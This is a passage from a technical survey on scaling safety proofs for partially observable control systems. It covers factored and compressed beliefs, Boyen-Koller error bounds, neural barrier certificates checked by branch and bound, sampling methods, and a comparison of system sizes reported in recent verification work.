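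A proof about the factored belief still has to account for the correlations that belief leaves out. Suppose two pumps share a power supply, so that either both work or both are faulty, with equal probability. Each pump has a fault probability of 0.5, so the factored belief puts the probability that both are faulty at 0.25, when the correct value is 0.5. A certificate that the factored value stays below 0.3 would be mathematically correct but would not show that the plant is safe.

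Boyen and Koller measure the error by *relative entropy*, which is a measure of how far an approximate distribution is from the true one, and they bound its expected value. Let $\gamma$ be the overlap of the transitions, which is the Dobrushin coefficient $\delta(T)$ used earlier. Each transition multiplies the relative entropy by at most $1-\gamma$, and observations do not increase it on average. If restoring the factors adds at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, the expected error never exceeds $\varepsilon/\gamma$.

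The total variation between two beliefs is at most the square root of half their relative entropy. (The paper's formula for this step contains an extra factor of $\ln 2$, which is right only for relative entropy in bits, whereas the paper defines it with natural logarithms.) If the factored belief in the unsafe states is at most $\lambda$ on every record, the true probability of danger at any one time therefore satisfies

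$$\Pr(q_t \in Q_u) \le \lambda + \sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{2\gamma}} .$$

With $\lambda = 0.05$, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the guarantee is 0.12. Reducing the extra term to 0.01 would require $\varepsilon = 0.00002$.

Such a small $\varepsilon$ is hard to confirm because its definition involves the true belief, which the program does not compute. Boyen and Koller give a sufficient condition that compares the belief just before and just after restoring the factors. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, no state's probability before this step may exceed its probability afterwards by more than 0.1%. The two pumps on one power supply fail this condition because the probability that both are faulty falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

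The value of $\gamma$ also depends on the structure of the model. For twenty independent on/off variables that each flip with probability 0.05, the overlap is 0.1 for a single variable but at most $10^{-7}$ for the combined state. Boyen and Koller prove that the rate of 0.1 still applies to the whole system as long as the approximate belief has independent factors, even if the true belief does not. If the parts interact, the guaranteed rate is

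$$\gamma^* = \left(\frac{\gamma}{r}\right)^{q},$$

where each part depends on at most $r$ parts and influences at most $q$. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and $r = q = 2$, this is 0.0025, and the extra term in the earlier example grows from 0.07 to 0.45. A part that influences many others therefore weakens the guarantee far more than one that depends on many others.

The bound is an average over records, so it cannot support a barrier certificate that has to hold on every record. Boyen and Koller warn that the error may be large after a very unlikely sequence of observations. The Hilbert metric from the section on stability would give a bound for every record, but its contraction factor approaches 1 as independent parts are added. For ten viewers without advertisements, the factor is within $4 \times 10^{-9}$ of 1, so that bound allows errors to build up to almost 300 million times the error of one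 step.

### Compressed beliefs

Belief compression replaces the belief with a shorter list of numbers, such as $c = Wb$ for a matrix $W$ with few rows. The compression loses nothing that the proof needs if $c$ determines both the probability of danger and the total probability, and if there are small matrices $N_{a,z}$ with

$$W M_{a,z} = N_{a,z} W \quad \text{for every action and observation.}$$

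The compressed list then has its own update, and a proof about it is a proof about the belief.

Symmetry can produce such a compression. Suppose twenty identical pumps break independently, the sensor reports only the number of alarms, and the operator either repairs all the pumps or runs them all. Then only the number of faulty pumps matters. The belief over this number has 21 entries instead of a million, and a quadratic certificate needs 231-by-231 matrices. If the operator can see which pump raised each alarm and repair that pump alone, the symmetry disappears.

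Most compressions fit a low-dimensional description to sampled beliefs and satisfy the equation above only approximately. In the viewer's model, for example, a compression could score low, medium and high interest as 1, 2 and 3 and keep only the average score. Certainty of medium interest and an even split between low and high interest would then both have an average of 2. But after no advertisements and observation $z_3$, the probability of high interest is 0.33 in the first case and 0.89 in the second, so no rule based on the average alone can give both answers. A small fitting error on past data doesn't help if the data include only one of these beliefs and a new policy leads to the other.

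A sound proof must either treat the summary as the set of all beliefs that could have produced it, or bound the distance between the true belief and the one reconstructed from the summary. In the first case, the set for an average score of 2 is the line segment between the two beliefs above, and the proof has to use the value of 0.89. In the second, the bound has to cover the error added at every step, as it does when the filter's model is wrong. Without either approach, a certificate limits only the summary, and the discarded part of the belief can contain any danger that the summary doesn't rule out.

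### Small reachable sets

The reachable beliefs may fill only a small part of a large simplex. The *covering number* measures how much space they take up by counting the balls of a chosen radius needed to cover them. *Control Theory Meets POMDPs* credits Lee, Hsu and Rong with showing that a program can find an approximate solution to a POMDP in time polynomial in this number. The result explains why some models with many states are easier to solve than their belief dimension suggests.

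In the Mars rover study, for example, sixteen locations and two rocks, each good or bad, give 64 hidden states, and a simplex grid in steps of 0.1 would have about $6 \times 10^{11}$ points. But the rover knows its location, and if the rocks start out independent and each reading concerns only one of them, they remain independent. Two probabilities and a location then describe any reachable belief, and a grid with the same spacing for each rock needs only $16 \times 11 \times 11 = 1{,}936$ points. The Crypt 6 benchmark is even simpler, with only about 20,000 reachable beliefs for its 70,000 states.

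To use a cover for verification, the verifier has to show that the balls contain every reachable belief, but finding the reachable beliefs is the original problem. *Control Theory Meets POMDPs* similarly objects that the reachable set is not known in advance during planning, which makes it hard to predict how fast an approximation will converge. If the verifier checks only the centre of each ball, the safety condition also needs a margin for the rest of the ball. This margin has to allow for observations that push nearby beliefs apart and for balls that cross a policy's boundary.

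### Learned certificates

A neural network can represent barriers that a low-degree polynomial cannot. Training it on sampled points produces only a candidate, which a verifier must check everywhere. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) identifies this check as the main computational bottleneck, limited by both the size of the network and the dimension of the system.

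Vertovec and colleagues use a *branch and bound* method. It divides the state space into small simplices and computes linear upper and lower bounds on the network, its gradient and the system's motion over each one. The barrier condition multiplies some of these quantities together, so the method also needs linear bounds on products. For example, if $x$ and $y$ both lie between 0 and 1, then $xy \ge x + y - 1$. Substituting these bounds gives a linear condition that is stricter than the original. If it holds throughout the simplex, that part of the proof is finished. If the bounds are too loose to decide, the program splits the simplex and repeats the check on the pieces. They report that the method can verify larger networks than earlier methods based on logical solvers.

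The belief space is a simplex, so this kind of division suits it. For beliefs that only jump, the verifier would bound the updated belief instead of the gradient. But the number of pieces can grow quickly with the dimension. Cutting every edge into ten parts divides the viewer's triangle into 100 smaller triangles, but divides the belief simplex for 16 states into $10^{15}$ pieces. Branch and bound reduces the work by splitting only where the condition is close to failing, though how much it helps depends on the certificate.

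More accurate bounds allow larger pieces. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses bounds on second and third derivatives and runs the checks on a graphics processor. If the error of a bound is proportional to the width of a piece, reducing the error tenfold in 15 dimensions takes up to $10^{15}$ times as many pieces. If the error is proportional to the cube of the width, the same reduction takes only $10^5$ times as many, but in 99 dimensions it still takes $10^{33}$ times as many. The paper reports tests on six systems and states that the amount of computation still grows rapidly with dimension and that very high-dimensional systems remain an open problem.

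Verifying the whole loop of controller and system has the same limits. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) call scalability the central obstacle. They observe that methods that split a network into cases cannot handle large networks, while methods that pass bounds from step to step lose too much precision. The growing enclosure in the pump example shows this loss. Their algorithm splits the controller's units and tightens the bounds on the system's motion together, while tracking how quantities at different time steps depend on each other. They report significant improvements over existing tools.

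### Sampling in high dimensions

Sampling avoids both large matrices and large numbers of pieces. *SCORE* (2026) estimates whether a stability condition holds by searching at random for the points where the condition comes closest to failing, then applying *extreme value theory*, the statistics of largest and smallest values. Within a ten-minute limit, it completed its procedure for a linear system with 500 variables, while a method combining neural networks with a logical solver handled no more than two variables.

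The sampling method's result is statistical, and the comparison makes proof look harder than it is. For a stable linear system, solving a single matrix equation gives an exact Lyapunov function, which takes an ordinary computer seconds at 500 variables. The test shows that the sampling method remains fast in high dimensions, but not that it can replace a proof for systems without this shortcut. Belief updates lack the shortcut because their equations have denominators and jump between actions.

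Samples from the belief simplex can also mislead. If a program draws beliefs uniformly, the probability that a particular state holds more than half of the belief is $0.5^{\,n-1}$. This is one in four for three states, about 1 in 33,000 for 16 states and $1.6 \times 10^{-30}$ for 100. With 100 states, a certificate for the limit $b(q) \le 0.5$ could therefore pass a million random tests without being checked against a single unsafe belief. Drawing beliefs from simulated runs avoids these unrealistic samples, but the guarantee then covers only runs like the simulated ones. Vahs and colleagues chose reinforcement learning for their information-gathering function partly because methods that sample the space uniformly scale poorly.

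### The largest sizes in recent work

The sizes reported in 2026 range from 12 to more than half a million, but they are counts of different things and support different kinds of claims.

| Work | System | Size | Type of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hudák and colleagues | Drone controller with three memory nodes | 520,000 hidden states | Verified for the model |
| Volk and colleagues | Board game, best winning probability | 22,469 hidden states | Verified for the model |
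| Sasaki and colleagues | Quadrotor with a neural network controller | 12 physical variables | Verified for 5 seconds |
| Vahs and colleagues | Floating robot with 8,000 particles | At least 16,000 belief dimensions | Run-time filter with a probabilistic guarantee |
| *SCORE* | Linear system | 500 variables | Statistical estimate |

The drone result covers many hidden states because Storm never represents a belief there. The result is therefore only an average over records. The board game involves beliefs, but the players' counting keeps the reachable set simple.

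Doubling the number of particles would double the floating robot's belief dimension without making its task harder. The robot's safety filter also guarantees nothing about beliefs that have not yet arisen. The quadrotor's belief has far fewer dimensions, but the safety proof covers every starting point in a region and every moment of the flight.
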